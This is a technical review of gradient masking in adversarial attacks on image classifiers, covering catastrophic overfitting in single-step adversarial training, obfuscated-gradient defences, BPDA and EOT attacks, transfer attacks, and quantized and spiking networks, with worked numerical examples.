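Changing the loss function can restore a gradient that was rounded to zero. It helps less when the computed gradient is large and correct but applies only to a tiny region around the input. If the slope reverses outside that region, a full-sized step can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Let s be the slope of the loss in the attack direction v, and let R(t) be the Taylor remainder, the part of the true loss that the first-order prediction misses after a step of length t:

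L(x + tv) = L(x) + st + R(t)

If the loss curves downwards at a constant rate K, then R(t) = −½Kt². The loss therefore peaks at t = s/K, returns to its starting value at t = 2s/K, and is below that value for any longer step.

The adversarial example may even lie in the opposite direction. Take a two-class model with one pixel, a budget of 0.1 and the loss

L(t) = 0.6 + t − 250t³

where t is the change to the pixel. With two classes, the label is wrong exactly when the loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.693.

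| Change to the pixel | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| True loss | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

FGSM raises the pixel by 0.1. The first-order approximation predicts a loss of 0.70 and a wrong label, but the loss falls to 0.45. Lowering the pixel by 0.1 would have worked. The second derivative at t = 0 is zero, so the second-order approximation gives the same wrong prediction.

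Shorter steps don't solve the problem. PGD with steps of 0.01 climbs from the original input to 0.04 and then alternates between 0.03 and 0.04, where the loss never exceeds 0.624. A random start leads to the adversarial example only if it falls below about −0.037, which happens 32% of the time. Ten restarts would all fail about 2% of the time.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, observed a similar reversal in real networks. They trained one CIFAR-10 network against FGSM and another against PGD, then attacked both with FGSM steps of increasing size. The average loss rose steadily with step size on the PGD-trained network, but not on the FGSM-trained one. Early in FGSM training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts, so the distortion developed during training.

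### When training rewards a weak attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained how training can produce a non-zero gradient that points the wrong way. Single-step adversarial training minimizes the loss on images altered by a single gradient step. That loss can be small because there are no high-loss images anywhere in the norm ball, or because the loss bends near each training image so that the single step misses them. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because the weights being trained also determine the attack.

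They tested this on an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The training attack took one signed step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a budget of up to 16/256. The table compares that network with an ordinarily trained one.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss after an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
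| Cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under one gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under a random step and one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained network had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so a flat loss can't be the explanation. But its gradients pointed in almost entirely different directions from the perturbations that a multi-step attack found. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the image.

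The adversarially trained network misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. Perturbations computed from its own gradient raised the error to 26.6%, while those computed on a different network, Inception v4, raised it to 36.3%. Its own gradient therefore added about a third as many errors as Inception v4's did.

Perturbations made using the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of images altered this way, compared with 39.2% of those altered using the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the gradient less useful for attacks in general, as well as making the network more resistant to them.

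### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first changed every pixel by α, choosing each sign at random, and spent the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′))

This attack is called R+FGSM, and its random step size α is half the budget. In the one-pixel example, the random step leads to −0.05 or 0.05 with equal probability. The slope is negative at both points, so the gradient step moves from −0.05 to −0.10, where the attack succeeds, or from 0.05 back to 0, where it fails. The attack works half the time with a single gradient computation, while FGSM from the original image always fails.

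On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%, which was higher than the error from two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions. But on a second adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps produced 41.6% error, compared with 37.5% for the randomized attack. The random step also strengthened the single-step attack on all three ordinarily trained networks, which suggests that some misleading curvature near images is common even without adversarial training.

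Training against the randomized attack, R+FGSM, didn't remove the weakness. An MNIST network trained this way correctly labelled over 90% of R+FGSM images but only 18.0% of images altered by 20-step PGD. Ensemble adversarial training includes perturbations computed on other networks, which the network can't weaken by changing its own gradient. This reduced the masking, and a two-step gradient attack was again stronger than the randomized attack. The resulting networks resisted perturbations from other networks much better but remained vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks.

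### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because multi-step attacks account for most of the computation in adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) revived it with a version of FGSM that starts at a random point in the norm ball. The paper also named the method's characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% even on the training images.

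Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time and can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In a repeat run with more frequent measurements, the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches.

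*SORA* describes the shape of the loss in a collapsed network trained with FGSM steps of 8/255. Accuracy was high after a step of 6/255 in the gradient's direction but dropped sharply after a step of 2/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of certain sizes and fails at sizes in between.

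A short iterative attack can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during training, while the network failed against ten-step PGD.

The first remedies made the training perturbations more varied or the gradient more stable:

- **Random starts.** These postpone the collapse. In experiments that *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports, a random start delayed it from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Fast is better than free* suggested watching PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping training when it falls.
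- **Recovery.** *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts work because they help training recover from a collapse. When researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse, the network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.
- **Gradient alignment.** *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GradAlign, a penalty that grows as the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point turn away from each other. It requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training slower.
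- **Larger noise.** *Make Some Noise* (2022) draws the initial noise from a region that can be larger than the norm ball and treats it as data augmentation, a deliberate variation of the training images.

None of these remedies is reliable in every setting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs with a budget of 16/255. *SORA* reports that the larger-noise method gave only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset.

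### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trace the collapse to gradients in which a few pixels have most of the slope. They measure this with a participation ratio:

PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

The ratio is roughly the number of input values that contribute substantially to the gradient. It equals d · cos²θ, where d is the total number of input values and θ is the angle between the gradient and the vector of its signs. For a CIFAR-10 image with a ratio of 768, a quarter of the maximum, the angle is 60°.

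A wide angle between the gradient and an ℓ∞ step does no harm when the loss is linear, but it becomes a problem when the loss curves enough to matter. The step moves even pixels with tiny slopes by the full amount, and those slopes can change sign along the way.

Mehouachi and Jabari found that the ratio dropped sharply when collapse began. They also found that training collapsed with ℓ∞ steps of 8/255 but not with ℓ2 steps of 32/255. That comparison is weak because the ℓ2 steps were about 14 times shorter, with an ℓ2 length of 0.13 compared with 1.74 for the ℓ∞ steps, and this difference alone may explain why the ℓ2 training was stable.

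One remedy uses an ℓp budget with p between 2 and infinity. Smaller values of p give more of the change to pixels with larger gradients, and the method lowers p for images whose gradients are concentrated in a few pixels. Lowering p also shortens the step, so the method's success doesn't show whether direction or length matters more.

On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 6/255, plain FGSM training gave 0.08% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 17.12% for the larger-noise method and 19.79% for the adaptive norm. At 2/255, where plain FGSM training didn't collapse, the three methods' accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

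### Labels hidden in the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden pattern, called a trigger, that someone planted in its training data. FGSM uses the true label to compute each perturbation, which can therefore contain a clue to that label. A network that relies on the clue will classify FGSM images well without becoming robust to other attacks.

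To test this, they added a training penalty that pushed new perturbations away from the running average for their class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start and no penalty ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, though its best checkpoint, saved before accuracy collapsed, had reached 12.63%. With the penalty, training ended at 14.76%.

The result is consistent with the trigger theory, but a penalty that makes perturbations more varied could also help for other reasons. Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. In a healthy network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, while in the collapsed network the groups overlapped almost completely. If perturbations contained strong clues to the class, we would expect the opposite. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the triggers make up only a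 small part of the perturbation.

They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs and left 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. One epoch of training on unaltered images could also reverse the collapse, though they report that it tended to return.

### Weights that drift

To study how the weights move during the collapse, Pan saved the current weights every 100 batches, along with an exponential moving average, a running blend of past weights that changes more slowly. Over the 100 batches in which the network collapsed, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

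Pan then evaluated networks at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For pairs of weights saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value along the line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so minimizing that loss does little to move them back.

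The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to the averaged ones whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. Pan applied it to a different training method, which also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.

Pan's mathematical argument assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, so averaging cancels it. But the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, where, as Pan acknowledges, the drift does have a persistent direction and resetting the weights fails. Random drift therefore can't fully explain the collapse that Pan measured most closely.

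### Where the explanations conflict

If Zhao and colleagues are right, collapse should lower the training loss, because the network has found an easier way to classify its training images. In their runs, accuracy under FGSM was 34% at the best checkpoint and 77% after the collapse. But Pan found that the collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the averaged ones.

These results may come from different stages of the same process. Pan measured about 1,200 batches around the collapse with a budget of 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues measured the final network with a budget of 16/255. Averaged weights also often have a lower loss than the current weights, which could hide an improvement in Pan's comparison. Tracking the loss of the current weights from before the collapse to the end of training would help settle the disagreement.

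Changing the norm, penalizing class patterns, penalizing weight outliers and resetting the weights all prevented collapse, so the success of any one remedy is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The explanations could also describe different parts of one failure, with gradients concentrating at the input and outlying weights appearing in the network. Both are compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' original point that a distorted network can satisfy the single-step objective.

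The starting weights also affect whether FGSM training collapses. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted already robust networks to new tasks using plain FGSM, and training didn't collapse at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. Compared with PGD training, which took four times as long, robust accuracy was on average 0.39 percentage points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255.

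Collapse became a serious problem at 16/255 when they updated every weight, but it didn't occur even at 32/255 when they trained only the final layer. This suggests that the distortion develops in the earlier layers, which fits the idea that the weights must move some distance from a robust starting point.

### Choosing the step size from the curvature

*SORA* tries to prevent collapse by shortening the training attack's step when the loss curves downwards. Let p be the sign of the gradient g. To second order, a step of size α in every pixel changes the loss by

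α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is negative, this is largest at α = ‖g‖₁ / (−pᵀHp). The method estimates the curvature by comparing g with g′, the gradient after a trial step of size α₀. Since g′ ≈ g + α₀Hp, the best step size is

α* = α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

The ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is 1 when the slope along the step hasn't changed and 0 when it has fallen to zero. *SORA* uses α₀ = 0.02 and limits the step to 2ε, which is 0.063 when ε = 8/255. The step stays at this limit until the ratio falls below about 0.68. A ratio of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04, and a ratio of −1 gives 0.01.

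Training already computes both gradients, one to create the perturbation and the other while updating the weights. The method therefore adds almost no computation, but it has to choose the next step size from a running average of the ratio over earlier batches. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

The cosine between the same gradients gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan measured the angle between the training attack and PGD and saw a similar decline over 200–300 batches.

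*SORA* reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 1.90% for the larger-noise method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the difference was much smaller, at 18.56% versus 15.52%.

The paper's tests show that the curvature formula matters only on some datasets. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its limit for almost all of training, so the formula can't explain the method's stability there. On PathMNIST, the step changed throughout training, and removing the formula cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel lowered accuracy only to 45.35%, which is weak support for the paper's claim that varied step sizes are essential.

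### Does a smoother loss make a network robust?

Another approach is to penalize curvature directly. This should make attacks easier to carry out, because downward curvature along the gradient can hide an adversarial example from a single step. It can also make the network less vulnerable, since upward curvature makes the loss rise faster and brings the decision boundary closer.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated this effect for a quadratic loss. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label and ν the largest curvature. If the gradient g points in the direction of that curvature, the distance to the boundary is

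(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With a gradient of length 1 and c = 0.1, the distance falls from 0.1 when the curvature is close to zero to 0.05 at a curvature of 40 and 0.033 at a curvature of 120.

Their method, CURE, penalizes the squared change in the gradient over a short step in the signed-gradient direction:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is that direction and h is the length of the step. They applied it for 20 epochs to CIFAR-10 networks that had no robustness under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose to 36.3% on a smaller network and 41.4% on a larger one. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%.

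To check for masking, they ran up to 100 steps of PGD on the larger network, which lowered the figure only to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs. The similar results are reassuring, but both attacks follow local slopes and could miss the same adversarial examples. A later, stronger attack reduced a published CURE network's accuracy to 37.57%, so most of the measured robustness remained.

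Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized the Taylor remainder over the whole norm ball:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x) · δ|

In the one-pixel example, γ is 0.25. A perturbation δ within the budget can change the loss by at most |∇L(x) · δ| + γ, so when γ is small, the loss stays close to its first-order prediction. The predicted loss can still be high, as it was for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s that FGSM attacked successfully.

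Qin and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss links slope to curvature. If a perturbation changes the logits enough to make the loss steep, the softmax also makes the loss curve. They prove that

|∇L(x) · δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the true class and e is the size of the error in a quadratic approximation of the loss. Suppose p_y is 0.9, γ is 0.02 and e is negligible. The initial loss is 0.11 and the slope can add at most 0.21, so the loss stays below 0.34 everywhere in the norm ball. The true class therefore keeps a probability above one half, and no allowed perturbation can change the label.

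A small γ can therefore imply real robustness, as long as e is also small. But γ is hard to measure, because its definition contains another maximum over the norm ball. Qin and colleagues searched for that maximum with 50 gradient steps, which gives only a lower bound on γ. This search could also fail if the loss is distorted enough.

Training with the penalty on γ still took fewer gradient steps than adversarial training with an ordinary attack to reach similar robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 0% robust accuracy with one or two PGD steps and 45.91% with four. Penalizing γ with a two-step search gave 44.50%.

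The next table gives results for larger training runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The weaker attack takes 20 signed steps, while the stronger one tries every wrong class as a target.

| Training method | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Penalty on γ | 54.24% | 51.13% |

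Accuracy under the stronger attack was 2.3 percentage points higher with the penalty than with adversarial training. Making attacks easier wouldn't raise accuracy, so the penalty seems to have made the network more robust as well. The weaker attack had ranked adversarial training higher because it overestimated that network's accuracy by more. Misleading curvature may explain some of the difference, although the stronger attack also changed the targets.

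The gain was larger on ImageNet at 4/255, where accuracy was 47.00% with the penalty and 39.70% with adversarial training. Training took 7 hours with the penalty and 36 with adversarial training. At 16/255, the penalty gave slightly lower robust accuracy than adversarial training (6.1% against 6.3%) and much lower accuracy on unaltered images (51.2% against 64.1%).

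## What can an attack do when part of the model has no useful derivative?

Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, and some of the operations they use have no useful derivative. For example, suppose a system rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 and passes the result to the toy classifier. The cat at (0.6, 0.3) doesn't change, so its margin is still 0.3. Moving either pixel by less than 0.05 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is exactly zero. The gradient is also zero for every other image, except those with a pixel at a halfway point such as 0.55.

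Over larger distances the output does change. With ε = 0.08 the attacker can reach (0.52, 0.38), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4). The margin there is −0.2, so the label is "dog". Any budget slightly above 0.05 is enough, whereas the classifier without rounding withstands changes of up to 0.06. In this case rounding stops FGSM from finding the adversarial example but also reduces the change needed to produce one.

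### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that comes from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns during training. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of an operation like rounding or because of numerical instability, as in a saturated softmax.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
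- Exploding or vanishing gradients occur in defences that apply a network many times in a loop. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the passes, and a hundred factors of 0.8 come to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a hundred factors of 1.2 come to about 80 million.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using the perturbation budgets in the original papers. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The table gives the accuracy of the seven after the new attacks, without any added adversarial training.

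| Defence | What it does | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a string of 0s and 1s | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial examples from distances to neighbouring inputs | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 0% |
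| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones a generative model finds likely | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can produce | 55% |

When a defence runs a loop, the attacker can search over a different variable, z. The attacker writes the image as h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, and then differentiates h instead of the loop. Against Defense-GAN, h can be the defence's own generator. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified digits that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these digits unchanged, but the actual defence searches imprecisely and altered them, so the attack failed. A different method, BPDA, succeeded against the actual defence on 45% of images.

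### Replacing a derivative on the backward pass

In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real model forwards, then backpropagates as if the component with no useful derivative were a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the component returns roughly what it receives, the attacker can use the identity function as the approximation. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the component's output and uses it to change the original image.

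For the rounded toy classifier, that gradient is (−0.99, 1.13). A PGD step of 0.03 leads to (0.57, 0.33), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.3), so neither the output nor the gradient changes. The next step leads to (0.54, 0.36), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4), and the label becomes "dog". The attacker keeps the unrounded image between steps, so steps too small to change the rounded image on their own can add up.

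Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output doesn't look like its input. With ten levels, a pixel of brightness 0.66 becomes 1111110000, where entry k is 1 if the brightness x exceeds k/10. Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry on the backward pass with a ramp:

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

Rounding every positive value up to 1 recovers the real code. (The paper says to round down, but that would turn nearly every entry into 0.) The defence's designers had built an attack that left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced it to 0%. Adding adversarial training had appeared to raise robust accuracy to 80%, but BPDA reduced that to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which does not use this encoding, kept 47%.

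The forward pass has to stay exact, because an attacker who uses the differentiable substitute there is optimizing against a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and became many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

### When the substitute misleads

BPDA gives a misleading gradient when the substitute's slope doesn't match how the component's output changes over the distance of the attack. If the rounding step also inverted the brightness, turning x into 1 − x, the identity's slope would have the wrong sign for every pixel, and each attack step would move the image away from the boundary.

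Diffusion purifiers are a less artificial example. They add noise to an image and use a generative model to remove it in many small steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how several purifiers change unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression left the images close to the originals, while diffusion changed their structure, so the identity is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier.

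Each diffusion step is differentiable, so an attacker could in principle use the exact gradient, but ordinary backpropagation needs too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved only the image at each step and recomputed the rest while working backwards. This roughly doubled the running time but kept GPU memory constant. The table compares the two kinds of gradient on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The energy-based purifier repeatedly nudges an image towards ones its network rates as likely, adding noise each time.

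| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Du and colleagues had retrained the energy-based purifier with smoother units, so the 6.08% applies to that version, not the original defence. Both versions scored about 50% under BPDA, which suggests that the original is similarly weak. The diffusion result is less surprising, because *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two earlier re-evaluations that put the robust accuracy of diffusion purification at about 46%.

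### Averaging over the model's randomness

A randomized model can give a different loss and gradient each time it runs on the same input. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) optimizes the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the model several times at each step and averages the gradients.

Suppose that raising one pixel increases the loss with an average slope of 1, and that the model's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 to that slope. The slope from a single run then has the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging the slope over 36 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the chance of a wrong sign to 2.3%. Unlike a one-step attack, PGD does some of this averaging even with one run per step, because 63% of its steps still change the pixel in the right direction.

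Stochastic activation pruning had been tested only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step and reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Random resizing and padding has about 12,500 possible outcomes. Its designers had attacked only a small fixed set of them, which left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered a larger attack computationally impossible. EOT draws new outcomes at every step, so it doesn't have to list them all. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

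EOT works poorly when the average gradient is small compared with the noise. If the average slope in the example were 0.1, the attacker would need 3,600 runs to be as reliable as before. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tried to exploit this in *DRIFT*. They trained four small filters that process the image before classification, with a penalty for gradients that pointed in similar directions. They proved that if the gradients are nearly perpendicular, a perturbation made through one filter rarely works through the others.

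That proof doesn't cover an attack on all the filters together. The average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length makes a 60° angle with each of them, so an ℓ2 step along it still raises all four losses, at half the best rate. With only four filters, an attacker can compute every gradient instead of sampling. Guesmi and Shafique report 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for one ImageNet network, but the attacker in that test didn't know the filters were there. They also report good results against BPDA and EOT, which is more relevant evidence, though it comes from the defence's own designers.

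Randomness also complicates scoring. An attack that checks the label after every step and stops at the first mistake can succeed by chance. If the model gets an image wrong 2% of the time, 100 checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one error. Du and colleagues re-scored images from an earlier attack on diffusion purification by averaging 50 runs per image, and measured 61.57% accuracy, compared with 46.88% in the earlier attack's paper. A randomized model's measured robust accuracy can therefore be too low as well as too high. Whether chance mistakes should count depends on how often a real attacker may try, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes the right treatment of randomness as still disputed.

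### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker can also avoid using the target's derivatives by running a gradient attack on another model, called the substitute, and submitting the resulting image to the target. This is a transfer attack, and it works when the two models make similar mistakes. The substitute can be a model trained for the same task or, if the target has rounded weights, the full-precision model it was made from.

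A transferred example often fails because it fits details of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Suppose the target's loss has the same shape as the substitute's, shifted sideways by 0.02. The substitute has two peaks within the budget. One is sharp, with loss 1 − 1000u² at distance u from the top, and the other is lower but flatter, with loss 0.9 − 100u². A direct attack on the substitute would tend toward the sharp peak because its loss is higher. On the target, the image from the sharp peak has a loss of 0.60, while the image from the flat peak has a loss of 0.86. With two classes, the label changes when the loss exceeds 0.69, so the target misclassifies only the image from the flat peak.

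Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, built this preference into the attack. They maximize

L(x′) − λ · max over ‖u − x′‖ ≤ ζ of ‖∇L(u)‖

The first term rewards a high loss, and the second penalizes steep slopes anywhere within distance ζ. Finding the steepest slope at every step would take too long, so they measured the gradient at one random nearby point. This approximation raised average success against seven ImageNet models by 5.3% for the iterative version of FGSM and by 7.2% for a version with momentum. Their final method samples 20 nearby points per step. At each point, it averages the local gradient with the gradient a short step downhill, which approximates the penalty's effect without computing a Hessian.

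A flat loss therefore hinders an attack around the original image, where it gives the attacker no direction to follow. It helps around the final image, where the loss is already high, because small differences between the models won't undo the attack. The attack needs the first term of the formula to get from one to the other, because an attack that only minimized the size of the gradient could stay on the plateau where it started.

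A small flat patch can also sit among steep slopes. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalizing gradients can trap an attack in such a patch, and adds a second penalty on how far the loss falls within a given radius. The second penalty may help in practice because attacks sample only a few points and can miss the steep parts. In theory, a gradient penalty that covered every point within the radius should already limit the fall, since the loss can't fall by more than the radius times the steepest slope inside it. The combined attack transferred better than six earlier ones.

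### Compression that hides gradients and compression that doesn't

Transfer and BPDA also help to show whether a defence resists attack or only hides its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
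- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat a clean result as proof anyway, and argued that it can't be conclusive.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks in *Keep It Real* on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compressor, Hyperprior, is designed to reproduce the original pixels closely. Another, CRDR, has a high-realism setting that fills in plausible detail so the result looks like a natural photograph. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The last attack uses a U-Net, an image-to-image network, which the researchers trained to imitate the compressor.

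| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| BPDA with the identity | 3.18% | 50.77% |
| BPDA with a U-Net | 0.02% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attacker who ignores the compressor does far better than one who differentiates through it. In a separate test with 400 steps, replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made almost no difference: accuracy was 78.74% with random numbers and 79.18% with the real gradient. BPDA found an adversarial image for nearly every photograph, which confirms the masking.

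For CRDR, exact gradients worked best among these attacks, and Räber and colleagues conclude that its robustness doesn't come from masking. The comparison rules out the extreme failure seen in Hyperprior, but the ten-step attack was too short. With 400 steps, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 24.36% to 6.46%, and it was still falling slowly between 200 and 400 steps. At 4/255, accuracy fell from 36.10% to 19.22%, compared with 7.68% for the low-realism setting. Part of that remaining advantage reflects higher accuracy on unaltered images, 62.02% compared with 46.14%.

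They also argue that because strong attacks succeed at large budgets, the accuracy left at small budgets must be real. This is weaker evidence, because an attack can find distant adversarial examples and still miss closer ones. All their adaptive attacks rely on PGD and therefore share its weaknesses.

### Quantized networks

Quantization stores a network's weights and internal values as small integers to save memory and power. The rounding can defeat a naive gradient attack, as it did with the toy classifier. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than their full-precision versions. But the evaluation used existing attacks unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the networks were more robust or the attacks were poorly suited to them.

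Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether quantization hides gradients in small networks that read brain signals and recognize which of four movements a person is imagining. They simulated 8-bit rounding in a form that allows backpropagation and attacked one quantized network in two ways. PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 22.57%, and examples transferred from the full-precision network reduced it to 22.78%. A direct attack on the full-precision network reduced that network's accuracy to 22.83%. If quantization had hidden the gradients, the transferred examples should have reduced the quantized network's accuracy clearly more than the direct attack did.

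This is good evidence against severe masking, especially as both attacks pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. It doesn't rule out weaknesses that are masked in the same way in both networks. Their gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the two attacks were nearly identical. Rounding coarser than the 256 levels of eight bits might also behave differently. The simulation seems sound, since a version running on a real low-power device gave the same predictions on about 97% of unaltered inputs and 98% of attacked ones.

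*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that transfer attacks often have a higher success rate against quantized models than against unquantized ones. It reports no measurements of its own for this, and the brain-signal networks showed no such difference.

### Spiking networks

Each unit in a spiking network sends either a spike or nothing, so every layer rounds its output. A unit with a threshold of 1 outputs 0 for an input of 0.7, and its derivative there is zero. To train these networks, researchers use the derivative of a smooth S-shaped curve on the backward pass, as in BPDA, and attackers usually use the same curve.

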